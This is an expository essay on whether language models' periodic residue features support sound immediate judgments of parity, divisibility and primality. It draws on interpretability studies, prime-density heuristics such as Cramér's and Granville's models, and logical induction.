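# Residue features as evidence in language models' judgments of parity, divisibility and primality

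## Residues, periodic features and answers given without working

The number 4,323 ends in 3, so it is odd and not divisible by 5. Its digits add up to 12, a multiple of 3, so it is divisible by 3 (4,323 = 3 × 1,441). It is therefore not prime, since a prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Anyone who knows these rules can work this out in a few seconds without long division.

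Large language models often answer questions about parity, divisibility and primality in a single word. Researchers have found features inside these models that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 integers, and so carry the same sort of information as a number's last digit. A model that answers "not prime" for 4,323 may be using residue features, but the correct answer alone doesn't show that it is. A model can contain such features without using them to answer, and it could also be right because it habitually answers "no", which is usually correct because most numbers are not prime.

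### Residues and base 10

The *residue* of a whole number n modulo T, written n mod T, is the remainder when n is divided by T, and T is the *modulus*. For example, 4,323 mod 10 is 3, 4,323 mod 2 is 1 and 4,323 mod 3 is 0. Numbers with the same residue form a *residue class*. Modulo 5, there are five classes, one of which contains 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on. Every integer belongs to exactly one class for a given modulus (East Tennessee State University, *Congruences*, course notes). Several everyday questions about numbers are questions about residues. Whether n is even depends on n mod 2, its last digit is n mod 10, and it is divisible by 7 if n mod 7 is zero.

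The shortcuts for finding residues work because replacing a number in a sum or product with another from the same residue class leaves the residue of the result unchanged. Whitman College's online number theory text states this property as part of a theorem. For example, 4,323 is 4 × 1,000 + 3 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 3. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10, 100 and 1,000, only the final 3 affects the residue modulo 2, 5 or 10. The same powers of 10 all leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 or 9, so modulo 3 or 9 the number has the same residue as its digit sum, 12. Both 12 and 4,323 leave remainder 3 when divided by 9.

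When divided by 7, the powers of ten leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then the cycle repeats. A rule for 7 uses these remainders as weights for the digits, starting from the right. For 4,323, the weighted sum is 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 39, and both 39 and 4,323 leave remainder 4. University of Houston's *Applications of Congruences*, a course text, calls this six-weight rule "pretty horrendous" and uses the number of distinct weights as a rough index of difficulty. The index is 1 for the modulus 3, 2 for 11, 6 for 7 and 13, and 18 for 19. Stein (2001), in *Rules for Divisibility*, proves the rule for 3 in two lines and leaves 7 as a question for the student.

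Two numbers are *coprime* if no whole number above 1 divides both. The moduli 3, 7, 9 and 11 are coprime to 10, and for these the last digit alone gives no information about the residue. For example, the numbers 3, 13, 23, 33, 43, 53 and 63 all end in 3, but their residues modulo 7 are 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 0, which covers every possible value once. The residue depends on every digit, because changing any single digit by one changes it. The modulus 4 is an intermediate case. It shares a factor with 10, and the last two digits determine the residue.

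Which residues can be read from the last digit depends on the base. In base 7, 4,323 becomes 15414, and the final 4 is its residue modulo 7. Parity is harder to determine in base 7 because it requires adding the digits (1 + 5 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 15, odd). If a language model handles 2 and 5 well and 7 badly, the most likely explanation starts with people's use of base 10, where the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5 but not whether it is divisible by 7.

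Primality has no such rule in any base. Neither 4,321 nor 4,327 is a multiple of 2, 3 or 5, yet 4,321 is 29 × 149 and 4,327 is prime. Proving that 4,327 is prime by trial division requires ruling out all eighteen primes up to 61, because a composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 65.8. A residue of zero modulo a smaller prime proves that a number is composite, while nonzero residues only raise the odds that it is prime, by an amount that one can calculate.

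### How a model holds a number

Before a language model processes a number, a *tokenizer* cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called *tokens*, and the model receives only an index for each token. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models and the early versions of Meta's Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper about building a calculator into that model, so 4323 becomes 432 followed by 3.

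Adding a comma can change how a tokenizer splits a number, so that the digits of 4,323 are grouped as 4 and 323. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, used commas to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right, and the models' arithmetic improved considerably.

Tokenization affects how a model learns parity. With one token per digit, the final token of a number is its last digit, so the model has only ten cases to learn. With three-digit tokens, the final token may be 3, 23 or 323, and the index for "323" doesn't show that it is odd. The model has to learn the parity of a thousand such tokens from how they are used in text.

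For each token, the model looks up an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a multilayer perceptron transforms the information already in the vector, and the layer adds both results to the vector. The vector at a given token after a given layer is a *hidden state*. The hidden state at the last token after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

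A *periodic feature* with period T is a direction, or pair of directions, in these vectors whose activity repeats every T integers. Usually it is a pair whose values for an integer n follow cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). These values are the coordinates of a point on a circle at an angle of 360° × n/T, so adding T to n goes once around the circle and returns to the same point. The positions of 7, 12 and 17 are as follows.

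| n | Angle for T = 5 | (cos, sin) | Angle for T = 10 | (cos, sin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| 12 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 72° | (0.31, 0.95) |
| 17 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |

The angles leave out full turns. On the period-5 circle, 7, 12 and 17 coincide because all have residue 2. On the period-10 circle, 7 and 17 coincide, and 12 lies opposite them because it differs from each by 5, half the period. A number's position on a circle gives its residue but not its size.

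For T = 2 the sine is always zero and the cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so one direction is enough to represent parity. The period-10 circle also contains parity, but even and odd numbers alternate around it, so no straight line separates them. A later component that relies on such a line could easily get parity from a period-2 feature, but not from the period-10 circle alone.

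Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a magnitude line with several circles. They modelled the hidden state for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle would form an ordinary helix, so they call the general version a helix too.

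### Immediate answers

An *immediate answer* is one that a model gives without written reasoning or tools. When the answer is one token, such as "odd" or "yes", the model produces it in a single *forward pass*, in which the tokens go through the layers once and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* tests models' immediate answers to maths problems ("CoT" is chain of thought, or written reasoning).

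The restriction to answers given without working matters because the number of layers does not grow with the problem. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, treat a forward pass as a circuit whose depth is the number of layers. A longer question makes the circuit wider but does not add successive steps. The model gets more steps only by writing a token and reading it back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, had already shown that writing intermediate tokens extends what a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can compute. So a model that writes out the digit sum 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 12 before answering has more computation available than one that answers at once, and a model that can run code can divide 4,323 by 7 instead of guessing.

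Immediate answers about divisibility need not be poor. The residue modulo 7 can be computed as a weighted sum of the digits, reduced at the end, and the circuits that He and colleagues consider include gates that can count within one layer. The limits of these circuits also concern inputs that grow without bound, whereas a model could memorise facts about small numbers. If a model's immediate answer about 7 is bad, the more plausible reason is that the model never learned a usable procedure in training.

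Across 43 benchmarks, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeds about half the time, without written reasoning, on questions that take a person around three minutes. Yet a commenter on the study's LessWrong copy reports that GPT-5.5 without reasoning cannot reliably spot multiples of 7, even below 100, when asked to count down and replace those multiples with a word. This is one person's report and gives no counts, and the countdown makes the task harder. Still, a person can decide whether 7 divides 84 in far less than three minutes, so overall ability is a poor guide to this skill.

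### From a feature to a judgment

To show that a model's periodic features explain its answers, and that those answers are sensible, evidence must establish that the residue is present in the model, that it can be separated from the other information there, that the model uses it for the judgment in question, and that the model gives it the right weight.

Evidence that a periodic feature is present often comes from a frequency spectrum. Researchers take the embeddings of 0 to 999 in order and measure how strongly they oscillate at each period. A peak at period T is called a *Fourier spike*. A spike alone is weak evidence, because Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 both in every model they examined and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Presumably people write round numbers more often than others.

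The standard tool for measuring separability is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property such as n mod T from the model's vectors. Raw accuracy makes results for small moduli look better than they are, since guessing gets half of all parities right. Fu and colleagues therefore report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for guessing and equals (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T) when the classes are of equal size. An accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 20% for T = 2 and about 56% for T = 10.

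They also proved, with a simple construction, that a spike of any size can coexist with a probe that does barely better than chance. The construction represents n by a single number, A × (last digit) + B × (the remaining digits). With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 7 lands at 35, 17 at 35.03 and 12 at 10.03, and the ten last digits form ten separate clusters. Raising B to 31 leaves 7 at 35 but moves 17 to 66, and numbers with all nine other last digits lie between them. A linear probe can then barely tell the last digits apart, though the spike at period 10 is exactly as tall as before. One of the networks they trained, an LSTM (an older design than the transformer), ended up much like this, with tall spikes and residues that a probe could not read.

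A successful probe shows that an outside classifier can read the residue, but not that the model does. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months on a circle of period 12, which a probe can recover, but the model does not seem to need this circle for addition. To find the month six months after August, it appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then convert 14 into February in later layers.

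An *intervention* tests whether a model uses a feature by changing a hidden state in a controlled way and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, reversed the circular representation of one digit of a number in Llama 3 8B, which moves the digit to the opposite point on the circle and so shifts it by 5. Reversing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in a minority of trials, but far more often than it would after a random change.

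But their prompt only asked the model to add zero to the number. Changing the number a model outputs when it copies or adds does not show that the same feature determines whether the model calls that number even. Testing this requires intervening while the model answers the parity question. Shifting the last digit by 5 changes a number's parity but not its residue modulo 5, so it should change the model's answer about evenness but not its answer about divisibility by 5.

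How much weight a residue should get depends on the question. The residue modulo 2 determines whether a number is even, so a model that can read it cleanly should be certain of its answer. For primality, a zero residue modulo 3 should make the answer a certain "no" for any number above 3, while nonzero residues should only make "yes" more likely. A model that confidently calls both 4,321 and 4,327 prime may well be using residues, but they are too weak as evidence to justify that confidence. A model that calls both composite could be ignoring the residues and relying on how rare primes are. Whether a model weights residues well can be tested by comparing the probabilities it assigns with how often numbers with the same residues are prime.

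## How much a few residues reveal about whether a number is prime

The right residue settles a number's parity, divisibility by 5 or last digit, but nonzero residues only raise the probability that it is prime. For example, neither 4,321 nor 4,327 is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7, but only 4,327 is prime. A reasoner who knows only their rough size and that none of those four primes divides them should give both the same probability of being prime, about 52%. That probability depends on how common primes are among numbers of that size and on how much each nonzero residue raises it.

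### The base rate

Primes become less common as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100, 12.3% of those up to 10,000 and 7.8% of those up to a million. The prime number theorem, which Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved independently in 1896, states that the count of primes up to x grows like x/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Goldston (2007), in *Are There Infinitely Many Twin Primes?*, concludes that a number n should have probability 1/ln n of being prime, which is 10.9% near 10,000 and 7.2% near a million.

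These are lower than the 12.3% and 7.8% above because the earlier figures also average over smaller numbers, where primes are more common. Ekedahl (2005), in *Prime number heuristics*, compared both versions with the true counts. Adding up 1/ln n for every n from 2 to a million gives 78,628 expected primes, and the true count is 78,498. Dividing a million by its logarithm gives 72,382, which is nearly 8% too low. So the right base rate for a test depends on how its numbers were picked. Someone who draws them evenly from below a million will get slightly more primes than someone who stays close to a million.

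Ekedahl calls the probabilistic reading "crazy", since a number either is prime or isn't. The probability describes the share of similar numbers that are prime, which is the best guide for a reasoner who hasn't factored the number. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from the same base rate when it discusses estimates about unproved mathematical claims.

### What a nonzero residue adds

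When the reasoner learns that n is odd, the probability that n is prime doubles. Every prime above 2 is odd, so ruling out the even numbers halves the number of candidates without losing any of those primes.

The same argument works for any prime p much smaller than n. One number in p is a multiple of p, so a share of 1 − 1/p remains, and that share contains all the primes above p. By the definition of conditional probability,

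P(n is prime, given that p does not divide n) = (1/ln n) / (1 − 1/p) = (1/ln n) × p/(p − 1).

The multiplier p/(p − 1) is 2 for the prime 2, 3/2 for 3, 5/4 for 5 and 7/6 for 7.

A reasoner who has several residues can multiply these factors together, because small primes divide numbers independently of one another. *Rhymes in primes* (Okounkov, 2022) derives this from the Chinese remainder theorem. In any ten consecutive numbers, each combination of a residue modulo 2 and a residue modulo 5 occurs exactly once, so knowing that a number is odd gives no information about whether 5 divides it. Half of all numbers are odd, and four fifths of those are not multiples of 5, so four in ten numbers meet both conditions, and these are the numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

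Near 10,000 the estimates can be compared with a count. There are 218 primes among the 2,000 numbers from 9,001 to 11,000.

| What the reasoner knows | Multiplier | Estimated probability | Actual share, 9,001 to 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the size of n | none | 0.109 | 218 of 2,000 = 0.109 |
| n is odd | 2 | 0.217 | 218 of 1,000 = 0.218 |
| ... and not a multiple of 5 | 5/4 | 0.271 | 218 of 800 = 0.273 |
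| ... nor of 3 | 3/2 | 0.407 | 218 of 534 = 0.408 |
| ... nor of 7 | 7/6 | 0.475 | 218 of 458 = 0.476 |

The prime 5 comes before 3 here because the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. Ruling out both raises the probability that the number is prime from 0.109 to 0.271, and using the digit sum to rule out 3 raises it to 0.407.

For primality it hardly matters which nonzero residue a number has. *An algorithm and computation to verify Legendre's Conjecture up to 3.33·10¹³* (2024) gives the probability that a number near x is prime as M/(φ(M) ln x) if it lies in a fixed residue class coprime to M, where φ(M) is the number of such classes. For M = 10 the coprime residues are 1, 3, 7 and 9, so the probability is 2.5/ln x for each of these last digits. Below 10,000, 306 primes end in 1, 310 in 3, 308 in 7 and 303 in 9. To judge primality, a model therefore needs only to distinguish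 zero from nonzero values of n mod 7, and a probe that recovers the exact value tests for more than this judgment can use.

### When the better guess changes

To be right as often as possible, a reasoner should answer "prime" when the probability is above one half and "composite" otherwise. Near 10,000, no probability in the table exceeds one half, so the best answer is "composite" for every number, even though the probability more than quadruples for numbers not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. In this range, a model that weighed the residues modulo 2, 3, 5 and 7 perfectly would give the same yes/no answers as a model that called everything composite. A tester could tell them apart only by looking at their probabilities.

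The base rate of primes is higher among smaller numbers, so fewer residues are enough to raise the estimated probability that a number is prime above one half. If F is the product of the multipliers, this estimate is F/ln n, which is above one half when n is below e^(2F).

| Primes ruled out as divisors | F | "Prime" is the better guess below about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 55 |
| 2, 5 | 2.5 | 148 |
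| 2, 3, 5 | 3.75 | 1,800 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 4.375 | 6,300 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 4.8125 | 15,000 |

These limits are averages, and primes are irregular at this scale, but the limit of 148 for a reasoner who sees only the last digit fits the counts well. Between 100 and 200, 21 of the 40 numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime, and between 200 and 300, 16 of 40 are. The formula fails for very small numbers. With 2, 3 and 5 ruled out, it gives probabilities above 1 for n up to 42. In that range, any number above 1 with none of these factors is certain to be prime, because the smallest composite without them is 49.

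The numbers 4,321 and 4,327 lie between the limits of 1,800 and 6,300. A reasoner who can rule out only divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 should give each number a 45% chance of being prime and answer "composite". One who can also rule out 7 should give each a 52% chance and answer "prime". Both reasoners get one number wrong, since only 4,327 is prime, and neither should be very confident in their answers.

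Near a million, a reasoner has to rule out all fourteen primes up to 43 as divisors before "prime" becomes the better guess. Passing that threshold improves accuracy only slightly. Near 10,000, always answering "composite" is right 89.1% of the time. Calling a number prime when it isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 raises that to only 90.1%, because 48% of such numbers are composite.

All of this assumes that primes and composites appear in their natural proportions. If a test instead has equal numbers of each, all near 10,000, the last digit becomes stronger evidence that a number is prime. All the primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but only about 33% of the composites do, so a number with one of those last digits is prime with probability 1/(1 + 0.33), or 75%, and "prime" is the better answer. A model that keeps answering "composite" for such numbers may be using the base rate for numbers in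 general, which doesn't apply to this test.

### Remaining uncertainty in bits

Yes/no answers hide most of what residues contribute, and entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, brings it out. If a number is prime with probability q, the uncertainty in bits is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit and a settled question has 0. Near a million, the base rate alone gives a number a probability q = 0.072 of being prime, which is an uncertainty of 0.375 bits. A parity check settles the even half of the numbers, since none of them are prime. The odd half have q = 0.145, or 0.597 bits each, so the average over both halves is 0.298 bits.

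| Divisors checked | Share of numbers that survive | Probability that a survivor is prime | Bits per survivor | Average bits over all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.072 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.145 | 0.597 | 0.298 |
| 2, 5 | 2/5 | 0.181 | 0.682 | 0.273 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 4/15 | 0.271 | 0.844 | 0.225 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 8/35 | 0.317 | 0.901 | 0.206 |

The reasoner becomes less certain about each remaining number as the probability that the number is prime rises towards one half. Average uncertainty falls only because more numbers are shown to be composite. A model that reports 90% confidence that every odd number near a million is composite is overconfident, even though its answer would usually be right.

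The four checks together remove 45% of the uncertainty, but they never change the best yes/no answer, which is "composite" in every row and right 92.8% of the time. They would help on a test that scores probabilities. If the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the reasoner gave to the correct answer, the last column shows the lowest average penalty that a reasoner with those checks can achieve.

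Checking for 3 removes 0.048 bits of uncertainty, nearly twice as much as checking for 5, which removes 0.025. The periodic features that researchers have found most prominently in language models, those with periods 2, 5 and 10, could bring a model down to 0.273 bits at best. The period-10 feature adds nothing once the model has the other two, because the residues modulo 2 and 5 already fix the last digit. A period-3 feature would be the most valuable addition, but to compute it in base 10 a model would have to use every digit.

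### Cramér's random primes and Granville's correction

Mathematicians use the same base rate and corrections to predict patterns among primes that they cannot yet prove. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as a random set. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) describes his model, in which each whole number n from 3 upwards enters the set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. A reasoner who knew only each number's size would assign the same probabilities.

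Cramér's model predicts well how many primes there are, but it ignores divisibility, so an even number is as likely to be in its random set as an odd number of similar size. Granville and Lumley point out in *Primes in short intervals* (2020) that the model therefore predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

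Twin primes, which differ by 2, allow a numerical test. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, there would be about 6,246 pairs below a million, but Ekedahl lists the true number as 8,169. Goldston explains the shortfall one small prime at a time. Two random numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, so the estimate must double. The probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 4/9 for two random numbers but only 1/3 for n and n + 2, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Continuing through the larger primes gives an overall correction factor of about 1.32, and with it Ekedahl gets an expected count of 8,247, within 1% of the true number.

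Andrew Granville built this correction into the random model by discarding every number that has a small prime factor. If Q is the product of those small primes, each remaining number n enters the set with probability (Q/φ(Q))/ln n. With Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, the factor Q/φ(Q) is 210/48 = 4.375, the same multiplier as for a reasoner who has ruled out divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Granville's full model uses more small primes as the numbers get larger.

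The corrected model is still a heuristic. It predicts that the largest gaps between primes up to x eventually reach at least 1.12 × (ln x)², compared with (ln x)² in Cramér's version. The largest known gap relative to (ln x)² is only 0.92 × (ln x)², and Granville and Lumley accept that the data do not really support either conjecture. But extreme gaps are much harder to predict than the average share of primes among numbers with given residues. Near 10,000, the formula for that share agrees with the counts to within 0.002.

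### Why the multiplication fails for large primes

Multiplying 1 − 1/p over all primes up to √n overestimates the share of numbers near n that are prime. *The origin of the logarithmic integral in the prime number theorem* (2013) sets out this estimate and the argument behind it, which is that trial division only has to go up to √n.

The size of the error follows from a theorem that Franz Mertens proved in 1874. For large z, the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes up to z is close to e^(−γ)/ln z, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Since ln √n is half of ln n, setting z = √n gives 2e^(−γ)/ln n, or about 1.123/ln n. The true density is 1/ln n, so the product is about 12% too high. Hardy (1922) did this calculation in a lecture and called the resulting formula false. *Discrete dynamics of Eratosthenes sieve* (2026) still leaves the error uncorrected in its estimates of how often particular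 gaps between primes occur.

The same error makes the final probability too low for a reasoner who updates one prime at a time. A number near 10,000 that is not divisible by any of the 25 primes below 100 is certainly prime. But multiplying the base rate of 0.109 by p/(p − 1) for each of those primes gives a probability of only 0.90, and for much larger numbers the result settles at about 0.89.

The error comes from assuming independence. Divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is exactly independent over any 210 consecutive numbers, because the pattern of residues then repeats. For all 25 primes below 100, the pattern takes about 2.3 × 10³⁶ numbers to repeat, and the numbers near 10,000 are a tiny, unrepresentative part of it. For example, none of them is a multiple of three different primes above 22, because the smallest such multiple is 23 × 29 × 31 = 20,677, yet the multiplication gives every such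 combination a positive probability. Hardy bounded the error in counting the survivors of the first r primes by 2^r + r. For four primes the error is at most 20 numbers, however long the list, but for 25 primes the bound is over 33 million, which is too large to guarantee anything about a list of 10,000.

By Mertens' theorem, the product would match the true density if it stopped at roughly n to the power 0.561 instead of n to the power 0.5. Near 10,000, that means going up to about 176 instead of 100. Ford (2020), in *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, etc*, calls the larger exponent "Pólya's magic exponent", and Banks and colleagues build their own random model around it. They choose the stopping point to match the known density of primes, so their choice doesn't explain that density. A reasoner with only a few small residues can ignore this mismatch.

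Such a reasoner also gains less from each further prime. The multiplier p/(p − 1) is 2 for the prime 2, but 1.1 for 11 and 1.01 for 97. Goldston notes that sieving by the 25 primes below 100 leaves 12% of whole numbers, and sieving by all 1,229 primes below 10,000 still leaves 6%. The extra 1,204 primes together halve the candidates, as the parity check does alone. Large primes have few multiples, and smaller primes have already ruled out most of those. About one number in seven is a multiple of 7, but only one in 26 is a multiple of 7 and not of 2, 3 or 5. Only about one in 800 is a multiple of 97 and not of any smaller prime.

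## What would make a quick guess about a number reasonable

A reasoner who has ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors should give 4,321 and 4,327 the same 52% chance of being prime, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. The statement "4,327 is prime" is a theorem of arithmetic, so it follows from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that 4,327 is prime. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Logical Induction* with a digit of π and trace it back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

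The reasoner's uncertainty here is *logical uncertainty*, meaning that the answer is mathematically determined but the reasoner hasn't computed it. More thinking can remove this kind of uncertainty, unlike uncertainty about how an unseen coin landed. An account of good guessing must include a standard for which probabilities are acceptable before the thinking is finished.

### Limited consistency and the presumption of independence

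The logician Haim Gaifman made the standard depend on what the reasoner can work out, in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004). Roughly, the reasoner's probabilities have to be consistent across a limited set of statements and the logical connections the reasoner can recognise, but need not respect everything that follows from the axioms. Someone who knows that no even number above 2 is prime must therefore give "4,322 is prime" a probability of zero, but may give "4,321 is prime" a middling probability until they find that 4,321 is 29 × 149.

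Consistency of this kind permits either 52% or 5% for 4,321. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu complain that earlier work on logical uncertainty, including Gaifman's, mostly concerns coherence and learning from past cases, and would not automatically enable a reasoner to recognise a good heuristic argument. They want a rule that gives a definite default estimate. If a reasoner has estimates for the probabilities of A and B and knows of no connection between them, it should multiply the two to estimate the chance that both hold, and revise the product if it later notices a connection. Multiplying the factors p/(p − 1) for several primes relies on the same presumption of independence.

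"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes a *heuristic estimator*, which takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. The paper lists six conditions for a good one. For example, the guess for a sum should equal the sum of the guesses for its terms, and adding an irrelevant argument, or repeating or reordering arguments, should not change the guess. The paper reports that no estimator is known to meet all six, so the presumption of independence is still used without an agreed formal definition.

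Fermat's last theorem shows how much an estimate can change when it is revised. For cubes, treating the relevant events as independent gives a probability of 1 that some positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. But an algebraic identity turns any one solution into infinitely many others, so the events are not independent, and closer analysis lowers the probability to 0. For fourth powers, the estimate starts at 2.8% and changes as Christiano and colleagues notice more structure. One of their corrections uses residues: every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5, which raises the estimate from 1.7% to 2.2%.

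A valid argument can also make a particular guess worse. Learning that 7 does not divide 4,321 raises a reasoner's probability that it is prime from 45% to 52%, although the number is composite. The update is still correct given what the reasoner knew. So one wrong answer, or one revision in the wrong direction, is poor evidence that a reasoner guesses badly.

### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a probability as a price. A share in "4,327 is prime" pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and a reasoner who gives the statement 52% must buy and sell shares in it at 52 cents. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders look at the prices and place orders.

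A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound. These bounds cover its net worth under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, under propositional logic, with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the reasoner always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day, and once the theorem is proved, every further share brings a profit of 50 cents.

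A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can compute its orders for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their construction requires traders' orders to change continuously with the prices, so if a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The algorithm merges more and more traders into one combined trader and searches each day for prices that leave the combined trader with no profitable trade. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

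### Why parity forces different probabilities

A trader can use parity to profit easily from a reasoner who relies only on the base rate, just by looking at last digits. Of the 2,000 numbers from 9,001 to 11,000, 218 are prime. Suppose that for every number n in this range, the reasoner will buy or sell at 10.9 cents a share that pays $1 if n is prime. The trader sells one share for each of the 1,000 even numbers and keeps the $109, since none of them is prime. The trader also buys one share for each of the 1,000 odd numbers, which costs $109 and pays $218. The total profit is $218. Prices of zero for even numbers and 21.8 cents for odd ones remove that profit.

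The general result concerns statements that look random to anyone with limited computing time. Let t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on be 1 for each true statement in an endless list and 0 for each false one. A *weighting* gives each statement a weight w between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity, and so picks out part of the list. The list is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

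approaches p as n grows, for every weighting that a program can compute efficiently from the position in the list and the market prices. In other words, no cheap method of selecting statements finds a group that is true more or less often than the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n then approaches p. Their example is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, for digits so far out that nobody can compute them in time. If those digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the probability approaches 10%.

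Selecting candidates by parity takes little computation, so it breaks pseudorandomness. Suppose half the candidates in an endless list are even, 40% of the odd ones are prime, and no efficient method predicts primality better than parity does. Overall, 20% of the candidates are prime, but the frequency is 0 among the even ones and 40% among the odd ones, so the list as a whole has no single pseudorandom frequency. A more general version of the theorem allows the frequency to vary from one statement to the next and requires the reasoner's probabilities to approach 0 for even candidates and 40% for odd ones. A reasoner who stayed at 20% for every candidate would lose money without limit.

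### Limits of the guarantee

The list in that example has to be artificial because primes become rarer as whole numbers grow, and even the share of odd numbers that are prime falls towards zero. For numbers too large to test in time, a reasoner can therefore make its error approach zero by assigning probabilities of primality that all shrink towards zero, whether or not it distinguishes odd from even.

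For smaller numbers, estimates based on a few residues eventually stop being good enough for a logical inductor. On the list "1 is prime", "2 is prime", "3 is prime" and so on, trial division settles the nth statement in at most about √n divisions. That counts as efficient, so the inductor must eventually give each statement a probability close to 1 if it is true and close to 0 if it is false. The same holds if the number on day n has n digits, because Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved in 2002 that a program can decide primality in a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits. Primality only becomes hard in the required sense for numbers with far more digits, such as 2ⁿ digits on day n, which a short formula can still specify.

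The guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if someone ruins its beliefs on one day, for instance by setting every probability on day 23 to zero. A language model's immediate answer about 4,327 is one early guess, with no later days for correcting it. Logical induction explains what is wrong with ignoring parity forever, but it can't be used to judge that guess. Limited computing time also doesn't necessarily determine one correct probability. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets about unproved mathematics and notes that "semi-rigorous proofs", an idea of the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, would involve inherent subjectivity.

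### Costs and shortcuts

Some standards from psychology apply to single guesses because they compare procedures over a finite set of questions. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) defines the best procedure as the one with the highest expected value of its answers minus the value of the computational resources it uses. For numbers near 10,000, checking divisibility by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 improves accuracy by only one percentage point over always answering "composite". If the resources used by those five checks are together worth more than 1% of the value of a correct answer, the resource-rational procedure is to answer "composite" every time.

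In his research on *fast-and-frugal heuristics*, Gerd Gigerenzer examines whether a simple rule suits the environment in which people use it, without calculating the time and effort involved. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), he and Daniel Goldstein studied rules that consult one cue at a time and stop at the first that settles the choice. A comparable rule for primality would check whether the last digit shows a factor of 2 or 5, then whether the digit sum is a multiple of 3. It would answer "composite" as soon as either check succeeds and "prime" if both fail. The rule's accuracy depends heavily on the range of numbers.

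| Numbers tested | Rule based on 2, 5 and 3 | Always "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 999 | 803 of 900 right (89.2%) | 757 of 900 right (84.1%) |
| 9,001 to 11,000 | 1,684 of 2,000 right (84.2%) | 1,782 of 2,000 right (89.1%) |

A person who learned the rule on three-digit numbers would do worse with it near 10,000 than by ignoring the digits altogether.

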